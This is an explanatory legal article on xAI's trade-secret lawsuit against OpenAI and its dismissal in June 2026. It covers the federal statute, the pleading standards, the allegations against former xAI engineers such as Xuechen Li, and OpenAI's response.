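# xAI v. OpenAI: the dismissal of xAI's trade-secret lawsuit in June 2026

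## The ruling in brief and the law it applied

In September 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, brought a trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in the federal district court in San Francisco. It accused OpenAI of obtaining confidential information by hiring away xAI's staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 15 June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), xAI's last complaint centred on a presentation that Xuechen Li, then an xAI engineer, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin concluded that xAI did not plausibly allege that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed any. She refused to let xAI file a corrected complaint, which ended the case in the trial court.

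Lin dismissed the suit "with prejudice", which means that xAI cannot bring the same claims against OpenAI again, as the Washington Examiner's *Judge dismisses xAI lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026) explains. The dismissal does not stop xAI from appealing. Lin ruled on the complaint alone, so neither she nor a jury has decided whether OpenAI ever received an xAI secret.

Elon Musk controls xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company. He co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and has since fought the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in court. On 18 May 2026, four weeks before Lin's ruling, a federal jury rejected a $150 billion suit in which he accused them of betraying OpenAI's original nonprofit mission. His claims in that case did not concern trade secrets, and the jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late.

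OpenAI was the only defendant in the case before Lin, whom President Joe Biden appointed. xAI is suing Li, a former employee, in a separate case, where he denies wrongdoing. When Lin dismissed an earlier version of the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026, she thought xAI might have valid claims against a couple of its former employees, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). Whether xAI had a claim against OpenAI, which recruited them, is a separate question that depends on how Congress defined misappropriation.

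### What an owner must show under the federal statute

xAI sued under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which Congress passed in 2016. Before then the owner of a stolen secret generally had to sue under state law, and federal trade-secret law was a matter for prosecutors and the Attorney General. The DTSA gave owners their own right to sue in federal court. Under section 1836 of GovInfo's *Title 18*, the official text, the secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, a condition that a chatbot on sale across the country easily meets. The owner has three years to sue, counting from the day it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

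An owner who wins can recover its losses and any further unjust gain the wrongdoer made, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the wrongdoer acted wilfully and maliciously, the court may award up to twice that amount in additional damages. The court may also issue an injunction, but to protect people who change jobs, Congress barred injunctions that keep someone from taking a job. Any conditions the judge attaches to the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "and not merely on the information the person knows".

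Almost any technical or business information can be a trade secret, such as source code, formulas, designs, methods or plans, even if it is not recorded anywhere. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, such as using confidentiality agreements and limiting who can open which files. The information must also have independent economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

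Until 2016, the statute required that a trade secret not be generally known to "the public". Congress replaced those words with a reference to anyone who could obtain economic value from the information. The change matters in a specialised industry. The public has never heard of most techniques for training a language model, but under the present wording a technique is not a trade secret if every competing laboratory already knows it.

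Besides owning a secret, the plaintiff must show misappropriation, which section 1839 of the same title divides into two kinds (GovInfo text).

The first branch is acquisition. A person misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. The owner can sue even if that person never used or disclosed the secret.

The second branch is disclosure or use without the owner's consent. Here too the act is not enough by itself, and the owner must show one of the following about the person who disclosed or used the secret:

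- The person used improper means to learn it.
- The person knew or had reason to know, at the time, that the secret came through somebody who had used improper means or who owed the owner a duty of secrecy.
- The person knew or had reason to know, at the time, that the circumstances in which they learned the secret bound them to keep it or to limit its use. Most employees who sign a confidentiality agreement are in this position.
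- The person found out, before materially changing position (by building a product around the information, for instance), that it was a trade secret and that they had come to know it through an accident or mistake.

"Reason to know" covers a person who did not realise that something was wrong but knew facts that would have alerted a reasonable person. When a company hears a secret second-hand, the dispute is usually over this requirement. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) relied on a 2020 decision, *Navigation Holdings v. Molavi*, to argue that the requirement has two parts. The recipient must have had reason to know that the information was a trade secret, and also that the person passing it on had obtained it improperly or was breaking a duty of confidentiality by sharing it. This is one party's argument, but the second part closely follows the statute,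 and the first is hard to avoid because someone who has no reason to think that information is secret can hardly have reason to think that it was stolen.

"Improper means" include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty to maintain secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. Reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it) is lawful, and so is arriving at the same idea independently.

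xAI's case came to depend on the inducement part of this definition. A company that persuades an engineer to break a confidentiality agreement has itself used improper means, even if the engineer did all of the copying. But Congress listed inducement as an improper means of getting a secret, not as a fourth kind of misappropriation. On the statute's wording, then, an invitation to take a secret is not misappropriation until someone acquires, discloses or uses the secret.

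### Why having a secret is not enough

Only those three acts count as misappropriation, and a person can have a trade secret without committing any of them. Lin wrote in her February order, "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation." Courts in California usually cite a 2010 state case about circuit-design software for this rule.

A state case matters here because federal and California trade-secret law overlap. The DTSA left state trade-secret laws in force, and California has its own, the California Uniform Trade Secrets Act. In *InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Lin, analysed a federal and a California claim together because their elements are "substantially similar", according to WilmerHale's *Federal Trade Secret Law Incorporates California's Particularity Requirement*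 (2020). California requires a plaintiff to identify its secrets with "reasonable particularity" before it can demand the other side's documents. The Ninth Circuit held in August 2025 that the DTSA has no such requirement, as Bloomberg Government's *Judge Went Too Far Striking Trade Secrets Claims, 9th Cir. Says* (2025) reported, so the title of the WilmerHale note now overstates the overlap. That difference is procedural, however, and the two statutes define misappropriation in nearly the same words.

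Silvaco, the plaintiff in the 2010 case, sold a circuit simulator, a program that lets engineers test a virtual circuit before they build a real one. It accused a competitor, Circuit Semantics, of putting stolen Silvaco source code into a rival simulator with the help of two former Silvaco employees, and it eventually won a judgment. Silvaco then sued Circuit Semantics's customers, including Intel, arguing that running a program that contained the stolen code was itself misappropriation. Intel had only ever had the executable version, the machine instructions that a computer runs and a person cannot usefully read.

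In *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel Corp* (2010), the California Court of Appeal rejected the theory. Presiding Justice Conrad Rushing, writing for the court, compared source code to a recipe and the finished program to a pie. The baker uses the recipe, but someone who eats the pie does not, even if they have heard that the baker stole it. Rushing also worried that the opposite rule would expose every buyer of software to a lawsuit whenever someone accused the seller of theft.

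An earlier passage of the opinion, on the word "acquire", matters more for hiring. The judge reasoned that acquiring something takes some effort directed at getting it, so a person who passively receives a trade secret, and neither discloses nor uses it, has not misappropriated it. He also accepted that wrongful acquisition may be actionable even if no use follows. The word "mere" is therefore important, because someone who steals a file can be liable without ever opening it.

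In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, trade-secret litigator Sarah Tishler treats the passage as the court's holding. That slightly overstates its authority. Intel never had the source code, so Rushing did not need to decide what follows when a company has a secret but does nothing with it, and he expressly left the outer limits of "acquisition" open. The rule is still well supported, because it follows from the list of acts in both statutes.

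California courts have also rejected the theory of "inevitable disclosure." In many other states, a former employer can argue that an employee's new job is so like the old one that the employee is bound to use the old employer's secrets, whatever the employee intends. As Beck Reed Riden recounts, a California appeals court refused to adopt this theory in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), reasoning that it would turn an ordinary employment contract into an agreement not to compete, which California public policy does not permit. A plaintiff in San Francisco therefore needs to show more than that a rival hired people who knew a great deal and gave them similar work.

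### When a company answers for its employees

A company can also be liable even if its managers and recruiters did nothing wrong. Under a general legal rule called *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work. This is called vicarious liability. If an engineer uses a former employer's secret in work for a new employer, the new employer may have to pay, even if none of its managers knew.

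The rule depends on when the person who took the secrets joined the competitor. Lin had addressed this point in July 2025 in *Flexport v. Freightmate AI*, a suit over source code that a former employee had allegedly taken to a competitor. She returned to it in a preliminary statement of her views on the xAI case, which the legal news service Mealey's carries. If a person steals secrets and then goes to work for a competitor, the competitor is not vicariously liable for the theft, even if the thief meant to benefit it, unless the plaintiff alleges that the competitor later used the secrets or that the thief used them after becoming its employee. According to Courthouse News Service, Lin reasoned that a broader rule would expose companies to a lawsuit whenever they hired someone who had improperly taken files from an earlier job.

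Two decisions compared by OpenAI's lawyers, who chose them to suit their client, illustrate the difference between claims that survive a motion to dismiss and claims that don't. In *Alert Enterprise v. Rana* (2023), the plaintiff alleged that an employee had conspired with a competitor, downloaded thousands of files, erased the traces and started the new job without returning anything. The court still dismissed the claim against the competitor because the complaint didn't support an inference that the employee used or disclosed the secrets once employed there. The claim survived in *Flexport*, where the plaintiff alleged that its former employee had kept the secrets and was still using them, that the new company had launched competing products remarkably quickly, and that one product worked much like the missing code.

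One objection to this rule is that a company could hire someone who has taken a former employer's files, ask no questions and hope to benefit. The company becomes liable as soon as the new employee uses the files on its behalf. That answers the objection in principle, but the former employer can't see what happens inside its rival, and its lawsuit must survive a motion to dismiss before it can demand evidence.

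### How a judge tests a complaint

OpenAI moved to dismiss the complaint under Rule 12(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A defendant making this motion argues that the complaint states no valid claim even if all the facts it alleges are true. The judge does not hear witnesses or weigh evidence. The motion usually comes before discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, so the plaintiff has to rely on what it could learn on its own.

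Two Supreme Court decisions set the standard. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused the regional phone companies of secretly agreeing to stay out of each other's territories, mainly because the companies had stayed out. The Court held that this was not enough, since each company might have had its own reasons for not expanding. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a Pakistani man detained by federal officers after the attacks of 11 September 2001 claimed that the Attorney General had approved his harsh treatment because of his religion and origin. The Court dismissed that claim too, and confirmed that the *Twombly* standard governs civil cases in general.

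A judge applies these decisions in two steps. The first is to separate facts from conclusions. The judge assumes that an alleged fact, such as "The recruiter telephoned on 10 July", is true, but gives no weight to a conclusion that merely repeats the statute, such as "The defendant acquired our secrets by improper means". Plaintiffs often make allegations "on information and belief", meaning that they suspect something but cannot yet confirm it. They may do so, but they still need facts that make the suspicion reasonable.

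In the second step, the court asks whether the remaining facts make liability plausible, which means more than possible but not necessarily probable. Facts that are merely consistent with wrongdoing fall short when a lawful explanation is more likely. *Twombly* requires facts that "raise a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence" of the wrongdoing, a passage that OpenAI's lawyers quoted.

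People have argued about this standard ever since. It can spare defendants expensive discovery and help stop companies from using weak accusations to get at a direct competitor's engineering records. But a plaintiff may need those records to show that its accusation is sound. This problem is worse for AI than for most products. As Beck Reed Riden points out, a company whose customer list has been taken will notice when a competitor starts calling its customers, but hardly anything visible from outside a language model would show whose code helped train it. Judges have still not relaxed the standard for AI cases.

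The court dismissed the case before xAI had a chance to prove anything. *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* (Moreno, 2026) accurately reported that the company "failed to plausibly allege" that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. Some press reports blurred the difference between allegation and proof. A caption in the Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) described xAI as having "failed to prove" that OpenAI induced the engineer.

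### An invented example: the engineer with a copied file

Suppose Dana is an engineer at an AI company called Alder and has signed an agreement to keep its training code secret. Two weeks before she leaves, she copies the code to a personal drive, with no work reason to do so. She then takes a job at a rival called Birch.

Alder already has a good case against Dana. Her agreement created a duty of secrecy, she broke it by copying the code for herself, and a breach of that duty counts as improper means. This is wrongful acquisition, even if she never plugs the drive in again. Her position would be better if Alder had told her to keep the code on her own laptop for work and she had forgotten to delete it. She would not have acquired it wrongfully, so Alder would need evidence that she disclosed or used it, though it might still sue her for breach of contract. Her position would be worse if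 she had wiped the logs, signed a statement that she had returned everything, or opened the code at her new desk to solve a problem for Birch, though she is free to use her general engineering skill in any job.

None of this makes Birch liable, because it only hired a capable person who did something wrong before she arrived. The table adds one fact at a time to this story.

| Further fact | Is Birch liable? | Reason |
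|---|---|---|
| The drive stays in a drawer at Dana's home. | No | Birch has not acquired, disclosed or used the code, and Dana has not used it at work. |
| Birch's recruiter had asked Dana to bring the code, and she handed it over. | Yes, directly | Birch induced a breach of secrecy and acquired the code by that means. |
| Dana showed part of the code to Birch's engineers in her job interview. | It depends | Alder must show that Birch acquired or used the code, and had reason to know that she should not have shared it. |
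| Dana uses the code to train Birch's model, and no manager knows. | Yes, vicariously | She misappropriated the code in the course of her work for Birch. |
| Alder writes to Birch with details of the files, and Birch goes on using them. | Yes, directly | Birch now has reason to know where the code came from. |
| Other engineers at Birch arrive at the same method by themselves. | No | Independent derivation is lawful. |

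The interview is harder to decide. If Dana's slides were marked "Alder confidential", or showed code that no outsider could have seen, Birch's engineers had reason to know. If she only described in general terms the problems she had solved, they probably did not, since candidates routinely do that. Birch could also rely on Rushing's reading of "acquire" if its engineers neither sought the code nor used it afterwards. Birch would not be vicariously liable for what Dana did in the interview, because she did not yet work there.

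Now suppose that Alder sues Birch. Alder knows from its computer logs what Dana copied and when, but it knows almost nothing about events at Birch. If Alder writes in its complaint that Birch "directed Dana to steal the code", the judge will disregard that as a conclusion. If it adds that Birch's recruiter telephoned Dana on Monday and that she copied the code on Tuesday, the judge will accept those facts, but they fit an ordinary recruitment just as well as a plot. Alder needs facts that an innocent recruitment would not explain. After the February dismissal, Beck Reed Riden suggested what those might be in xAI's case: a recruiter's explicit instruction to bring confidential material, a job offer conditional on delivering it, or signs of the missing information in the rival's products or internal systems.

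## Summer 2025: an engineer leaves xAI and is sued

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024, the year he finished a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, as one of its first twenty or so engineers. He helped develop and train Grok, and his work gave him access to every part of the company's technology. He signed a confidentiality agreement on the day he started. These details, and most of what is known about his departure, come from the *Complaint* (2025) that xAI filed when it sued him on 28 August 2025, which gives only the company's account. Li denies wrongdoing, and no court is known to have reached a final decision about what he did.

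### Li's last days at the company

xAI paid Li partly in shares, and in the summer of 2025 it arranged for him to sell some of them. The first sale brought him more than $4.7 million, which he received on 23 July. According to xAI, he then persuaded the company to arrange a second sale, and it agreed because it wanted to keep him. That sale brought another $2.2 million on 25 July, for a total of about $7 million.

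xAI alleges that on the day the second payment arrived, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. It says he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs to hide what he had done. xAI's August complaint described the material only in general terms, as "cutting-edge AI technologies with features superior to those offered by ChatGPT". By 3 September the accusation was more specific, and Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li was accused of stealing xAI's "entire code base".

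Li resigned on 28 July. xAI says he had already accepted a job at OpenAI, starting on 19 August. In its answer to xAI's later suit, OpenAI (2025) said it sent him the offer on 28 July and that he accepted by 1 August. Both accounts can be right only if Li received the offer, accepted it and resigned on the same day. By OpenAI's dates, the alleged copying came three days before the formal offer, although OpenAI admits it was already talking to him about a job that month. xAI later based much of its case against OpenAI on those weeks of recruitment, especially on a presentation it says Li gave.

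On his last day, 1 August, Li signed a certification that he had searched for and returned all of xAI's documents. xAI says this was false, and that it let him leave without further investigation because it believed him. It says it discovered this on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software that monitors data leaving the company. It wrote to him the same day to demand the files back.

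### The admission that xAI describes

Li hired a criminal defence lawyer and met xAI at its lawyers' offices on 14 and 15 August. xAI says he admitted, with his lawyer present and in a handwritten statement, that he had intentionally taken its files and covered his tracks. On 18 August he signed a document that allowed forensic experts to copy his devices and accounts, and xAI to delete any of its confidential information found there.

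The arrangement soon broke down. xAI says Li did not provide the password to the most important account, and that he had changed that password on 11 August after receiving the company's letter. It also says it found several accounts he had not mentioned. His lawyer replied that Li did not remember the password or the other accounts. xAI sued ten days after Li signed.

A handwritten confession is unusually strong evidence in a trade-secret case, but this one has limits. Admitting that he took files does not settle whether they legally qualify as trade secrets. Li's lawyers might also try to keep the confession out of a trial, because the federal rules of evidence generally exclude statements made in settlement talks, and xAI itself calls these meetings negotiations. Most important for the later case, xAI does not say that Li admitted giving anything to OpenAI.

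Li's denial of wrongdoing is hard to reconcile with the admission as xAI describes it. In September 2025 his lawyers reportedly made arguments about self-incrimination rather than the events of 25 July, so there is no known account of that day from him.

### The lawsuit and the restraining order

xAI sued Li for breach of contract, misappropriation under the DTSA, fraud and violation of a California law against unauthorised access to computer data. As Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) pointed out, xAI neither named OpenAI as a defendant nor alleged that Li had ended up working there. Other coverage was looser. BNN Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI sues engineer for allegedly taking secrets to OpenAI* (2025) referred to "his new job at OpenAI earlier this month".

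The company also asked Judge Lin, who presided over this case too, for a temporary restraining order. This short emergency order prevents further harm until the judge can consider a longer-lasting preliminary injunction. At a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue the restraining order, according to Bloomberg Law, but worried that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself. The judge signed it that day.

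The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) sets out the terms. Lin modified the draft before signing it. She gave Li three business days to hand over his personal devices and online accounts. Examiners could then have them for up to fourteen days to find and remove xAI's information. Li had to supply his passwords, help xAI recover any he had forgotten, and list in writing every place where he had stored or opened the information. He could buy new devices and open new accounts if he transferred nothing from the old ones. Lin limited these demands to devices and accounts that Li had created or used since joining xAI, and she barred him from using, sharing or destroying xAI's information.

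Two other terms affected his new job. Li could not have any role in generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its information. He also could not communicate about generative AI with those companies' employees, suppliers or customers. Read literally, the second ban would have covered talking about generative AI with anyone who paid for ChatGPT.

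These terms are in tension with the DTSA's rule that an injunction may not keep a person from taking a job. One answer is that the restriction was temporary, applied only to generative AI, and was based on the files Li had allegedly copied, not on what he knew. But it would end only when xAI gave its confirmation, so the company had considerable influence over when he could start work.

Lin wrote that the evidence established the elements needed for a restraining order, which normally include a likelihood that the plaintiff will win. Beck Reed Riden therefore treated the order as a finding that xAI would probably succeed against Li. But Lin made this provisional finding only five days after the suit began, and after Li's lawyer had conceded that some order would follow.

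OpenAI then withdrew its offer. In October it confirmed this, without explaining the decision in detail, and said that Li had never joined the company, although Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) had described OpenAI as his "new employer". From 2 September, Lin's order kept him from any generative-AI work at OpenAI, which is most of what the company does. His planned start date had passed two weeks before the hearing, so something else must have delayed him at first. The order protected xAI in the short term but later weakened its claim against OpenAI, since someone who never worked there could not have used the files in his work there.

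### The FBI searches and the right to silence

By the time of the hearing, Li was also facing a criminal investigation. Beck Reed Riden, citing Li's court filings, reports that FBI agents with warrants searched Li, his home, his car and his hotel room on 27 August, the day before xAI sued. The agents seized three phones, several computers, a flash drive, notebooks and bank receipts, and the authorities told Li that he was the subject of a federal investigation. To issue a search warrant, a judge must find probable cause to believe that agents will find evidence of a crime, which is far less than proof of guilt. A search also does not mean that the person has been charged.

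The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to give evidence against themselves, even in a civil lawsuit if their answers could help prosecutors. Much of what Lin had ordered Li to provide could have helped prosecutors. If he listed the accounts where he had kept xAI's files, he would admit that he had kept them, and if he supplied the password to an account, he would show that he controlled it. His lawyers complained that xAI had designed its requests to give law enforcement a "link in the chain".

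Lin had expected this objection. Her order of 2 September gave Li one day to identify the parts he would refuse to obey on Fifth Amendment grounds. She added that the bans on using the files and on working in generative AI did not appear to raise the problem, presumably because he could obey them without disclosing anything. She also set deadlines of seven days for sworn answers to xAI's written questions and copies of documents, and ten days for a deposition, in which lawyers question a witness under oath.

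On 9 September Lin ruled that Li had to attend the deposition and respond to xAI's requests, but could invoke the Fifth Amendment one question at a time. xAI could dispute each claim of protection, and Li could not use a blanket refusal to withhold harmless facts along with incriminating ones. Lin also allowed xAI to start seeking evidence from third parties "without further delay". These could include cloud-storage companies and even OpenAI, which was not a defendant in Li's case.

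A civil jury, unlike a criminal one, may infer from a defendant's refusal to answer that the answer would have hurt his case. Li therefore had to choose between helping prosecutors and damaging his defence against xAI. The inference would be much less useful against OpenAI, because Li's refusal to discuss his own accounts is poor evidence of what OpenAI's recruiters and engineers knew.

### Why xAI had a stronger claim against Li than against OpenAI

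xAI could build its case against Li largely from its own records. It had his signed agreement, its security logs and the admission that it says he made. It accused him of acquiring the files by theft, misrepresentation and breach of his duty of secrecy, and wrongful acquisition is enough for a claim under the DTSA.

The contract gave xAI a second claim against Li. His agreement covered any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage, which is a broader category than trade secrets. If a court decided that some of the files were not trade secrets, xAI could still argue that Li had broken his promise to protect and return them, but it could not argue this against OpenAI, which had made no such promise.

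The evidence against Li also did not implicate OpenAI. xAI traced the files to storage that Li controlled. Its August complaint said a competitor could use them, for example to save billions of dollars in research, but did not allege that any competitor had done so. OpenAI denies that it asked Li to download code, received any from him, or learned from him what he had done. As the defendant, OpenAI has an interest in denying this, but xAI had to supply facts showing otherwise.

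The timing is the most suspicious part of the story, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI encouraged Li to copy files. Within six days, while OpenAI was recruiting him, Li collected about $7 million, allegedly copied the files and resigned. An engineer might copy files without telling anyone, either to impress a new employer or to keep a copy of his own work.

### What a conviction could show about OpenAI

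Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime under section 1832 of Title 18, punishable by up to ten years in prison per count. According to Beck Reed Riden, prosecutors would have to prove that the information was a trade secret connected with interstate or international commerce, and that Li stole it or obtained it improperly. They would also have to prove that he knew it was proprietary, intended to use it for someone other than its owner, and knew that the owner would be harmed.

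Prison sentences for trade-secret crimes vary widely. In December 2024 Klaus Pflugbeil received two years after pleading guilty to conspiring to send an electric-vehicle company's trade secrets. Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole formulas for coatings, received fourteen years in 2022. The jury had also convicted her of economic espionage and wire fraud, so her sentence is a poor guide to what Li might face.

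A conviction would require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so it would be strong evidence that Li stole xAI's secrets. But prosecutors would not have to prove that OpenAI did anything. The element about using the information for someone else concerns Li's intent, and a jury could find that he meant to benefit OpenAI even if nobody there knew about it. OpenAI would also not be a party to the criminal case, so the verdict would not bind it, and it could still dispute the theft in its own lawsuit.

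Tishler, of Beck Reed Riden, argued that a conviction would "dramatically strengthen" xAI's position, because the remaining dispute would be about what OpenAI knew and when. She was right about the remaining dispute but probably overestimated how much a conviction would help xAI. Its suit against OpenAI later failed over OpenAI's own knowledge and conduct, not over whether Li had taken anything.

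The evidence from a prosecution could matter more to OpenAI than the verdict. A forensic report might show whether the files left Li's accounts and where they went. If he pleaded guilty, he might have to describe what he did with them, and prosecutors could offer him leniency for testifying about other people. Such evidence could implicate OpenAI or support its denials. An acquittal would not decide the civil case, because there xAI needs to show only that its claims are more likely true than not.

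As of early December 2026 there is no known charge against Li. Lin had scheduled a preliminary injunction hearing for 2 December 2025, the last known date in the civil case, but its outcome is not known. She had first set the hearing for 7 October, the day the restraining order was due to expire. The court let the two sides agree on a later date only if they also agreed to extend the order, so Li probably remained under its restrictions through the autumn. In February 2026 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) still described the case as a separate action against an engineer who had "intended to join OpenAI".

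## Autumn 2025: xAI's accusations against OpenAI and OpenAI's answer

On 24 September 2025, four weeks after suing Li, xAI sued OpenAI. It alleged that OpenAI had poached at least eight xAI employees, including Li, to obtain its secrets. Courthouse News' *Elon Musk’s xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2025) quotes xAI as calling this a "strategic campaign". xAI said OpenAI was responding to Grok overtaking ChatGPT on measures of performance.

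Most of the complaint concerned three people: Li, a second engineer named Jimmy Fraiture, and a senior finance executive whom xAI did not name. xAI claimed that OpenAI had hired all three to get xAI's trade secrets (Brittain, 2025, *Musk's xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets*). xAI also named five other people who had moved to OpenAI.

### One recruiter and two engineers

xAI's main theory was inducement. It said OpenAI had picked Li and Fraiture because they could reach the source code, and had offered them large pay packages to steal it on their way out, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) reported. It had no message in which anyone at OpenAI asked for code, so it relied on circumstances. The same OpenAI recruiter, Tifa Chen, dealt with both engineers. She wrote to both on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and each man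 allegedly copied xAI's files within three days of receiving a job offer or shortly before one arrived.

OpenAI confirmed many of the dates in its answer to the complaint. The others are xAI's allegations.

| Date in 2025 | Event | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Li gives OpenAI an interview presentation that contains confidential information. | Denies that he gave one |
| 17 July | Chen sends Fraiture a calendar invitation. | Admits it |
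| 24 July | Chen sends Li a link to an online folder. Fraiture is due to visit OpenAI the same day. | Admits both, and says the folder held recruiting papers |
| 25 July | Li copies xAI's source code to his own cloud account. | Says it does not know |
| 28 July | OpenAI sends Li a job offer. | Admits it |
| 29 and 30 July | OpenAI sends Fraiture an offer, and he accepts. | Admits it |
| 31 July | Fraiture copies source code to a personal device. | Says it does not know |
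| 2 September | Fraiture starts work at OpenAI. | Admits it |

These dates fit xAI's theory better for Li than for Fraiture. xAI alleged that OpenAI was "unsatisfied" with Li's presentation, "strung Li along" for more than a week, and offered him a job only after he had taken the code, which would make the offer a reward for taking it. Fraiture had already accepted his offer when he allegedly copied anything, so OpenAI can hardly have been withholding the job until he did. OpenAI's lawyers mixed up the order of events in Li's case, writing in both of their October filings that xAI accused him of downloading the code after accepting an offer. That does not fit OpenAI's own date for the offer.

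xAI also drew attention to a two-letter message. About four hours after Li downloaded the code, Chen wrote "nw!" to him on Signal, according to Belanger (2026), in *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*. xAI read this as "no way!", the reaction of someone delighted to hear about the code. OpenAI says it meant "no worries", which is what people usually mean by it, and that Chen did not know about the alleged downloading.

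The use of Signal is also weak evidence. People passing on stolen code would have reason to use it, but so would an engineer discussing a job with a competitor, who would want to keep the conversation off his employer's systems.

### What xAI said about the others

Fraiture was an early xAI engineer, and xAI says it offered him, like Li, millions of dollars in cash and shares. OpenAI's motion to dismiss summarised xAI's allegation that he used AirDrop, Apple's feature for sending files between nearby devices, to move source code and other secrets from his work laptop to a personal device. He allegedly kept the code for at least a few weeks and was not forthcoming with xAI about what he had downloaded. xAI later alleged that the files included a recording of a staff meeting at which Musk discussed the company's plans, future products and commercial contracts.

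Unlike Li, Fraiture joined OpenAI, so OpenAI could have been vicariously liable if he had used the files there. But xAI itself alleged, on information and belief, that he had deleted the code while on garden leave, the period when a departing employee is still on the payroll but has stopped working. OpenAI's lawyers argued that if the code was gone before 2 September, he could not have used it at OpenAI. This does not quite follow, because an engineer could pass a file on before deleting it, or remember what was in it. However, xAI did not allege that Fraiture had done either.

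The finance executive had no experience of AI data centres before he joined xAI, where he worked for three months. xAI said he learned there how it builds data centres so quickly, which it called its "secret sauce". Keegan, in *Musk’s xAI sues OpenAI, alleging theft of trade secrets*, notes that xAI completed Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, in 122 days. The executive then took what xAI described as a lesser job at OpenAI, working on data centres. He declined to sign a termination certificate. When xAI wrote to him about confidentiality, he replied with an obscenity and told the company to leave him alone. xAI included a screenshot of his email in the complaint as evidence of his intent.

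OpenAI answered that xAI did not accuse him of downloading, keeping, disclosing or using anything. It noted that xAI had quoted him as calling the "data center team" the secret sauce, and argued that a team of people is not a trade secret. OpenAI said he left because he refused to take part in unlawful activity he had seen at xAI, which he described in an arbitration demand against the company. It also said he had no contact with OpenAI until several weeks after he resigned. If that is true, OpenAI could not have lured him away in what xAI called a "corrupt bargain". But the arbitration demand is only an accusation, and the date of first contact does not show what he may have told OpenAI afterwards.

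In its original complaint, xAI described the former duties of the five other employees but accused them of nothing except leaving. Its amended complaint added allegations about three of them. Courthouse News Service reports that two admitted keeping xAI work chats on their personal devices after they left, and later sharing the information with a third party whom xAI did not identify. xAI alleged that another tried to open an internal xAI document about data-centre optimisation after starting at OpenAI. This was one of the few allegations about anyone's conduct while employed at OpenAI, but the attempt failed, so the employee did not acquire the document's contents. xAI still accused the remaining two only of leaving.

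### Three claims that rested on one

xAI brought three legal claims. The first was misappropriation under the DTSA. The second, intentional interference with prospective economic advantage, is a claim under California law that a defendant wrongfully disrupted a relationship from which the plaintiff expected to profit. The third came under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a plaintiff to sue a business over conduct that some other law forbids.

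xAI's second and third claims would fail if its DTSA claim did. A plaintiff can sue for interference only if the defendant's conduct was also wrongful in some other way, and the only other wrong xAI alleged was a violation of the DTSA. Its unfair competition claim relied on the same violation.

OpenAI argued that the two state claims should fail in any event, because the California Uniform Trade Secrets Act supersedes other state-law claims based on the same facts as a misappropriation. This applies even when the plaintiff, like xAI, has not sued under that act. In *Albert's Organics v. Holzman* (2020), which OpenAI cited, a federal court in the same district held that the act superseded both kinds of claim.

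xAI seems to have dropped the interference claim when it amended its complaint in October. Daily Journal's *xAI’s lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* mentions only the DTSA and unfair competition.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied on 2 October with a motion to dismiss and an answer, the document in which a defendant responds to a complaint paragraph by paragraph and gives its own version of events. OpenAI put its most striking evidence in the answer.

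That evidence concerned the link of 24 July. xAI had alleged, on information and belief, that Chen sent Li the address of "a cloud storage location" the day before Li copied the code, which suggested that OpenAI had given him somewhere to put it. OpenAI reproduced Chen's recruiting emails and the contents of the folder, which were documents about the pay and benefits that would come with a future offer. Chen sent an updated link with the offer a few days later. OpenAI says Li could not upload files to the folder or download files from it. It accused xAI of deliberately leaving the emails out, since xAI had access to Li's email.

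This explanation is persuasive, but OpenAI generally could not rely on it in the motion, where the judge takes xAI's alleged facts as true. Its lawyers therefore made the narrower point that xAI had accused Li of uploading the code to a personal cloud account, but not of putting it in OpenAI's folder or sending it to OpenAI in any other way. Lin could consider that gap without looking at any emails, because it was in xAI's own allegations.

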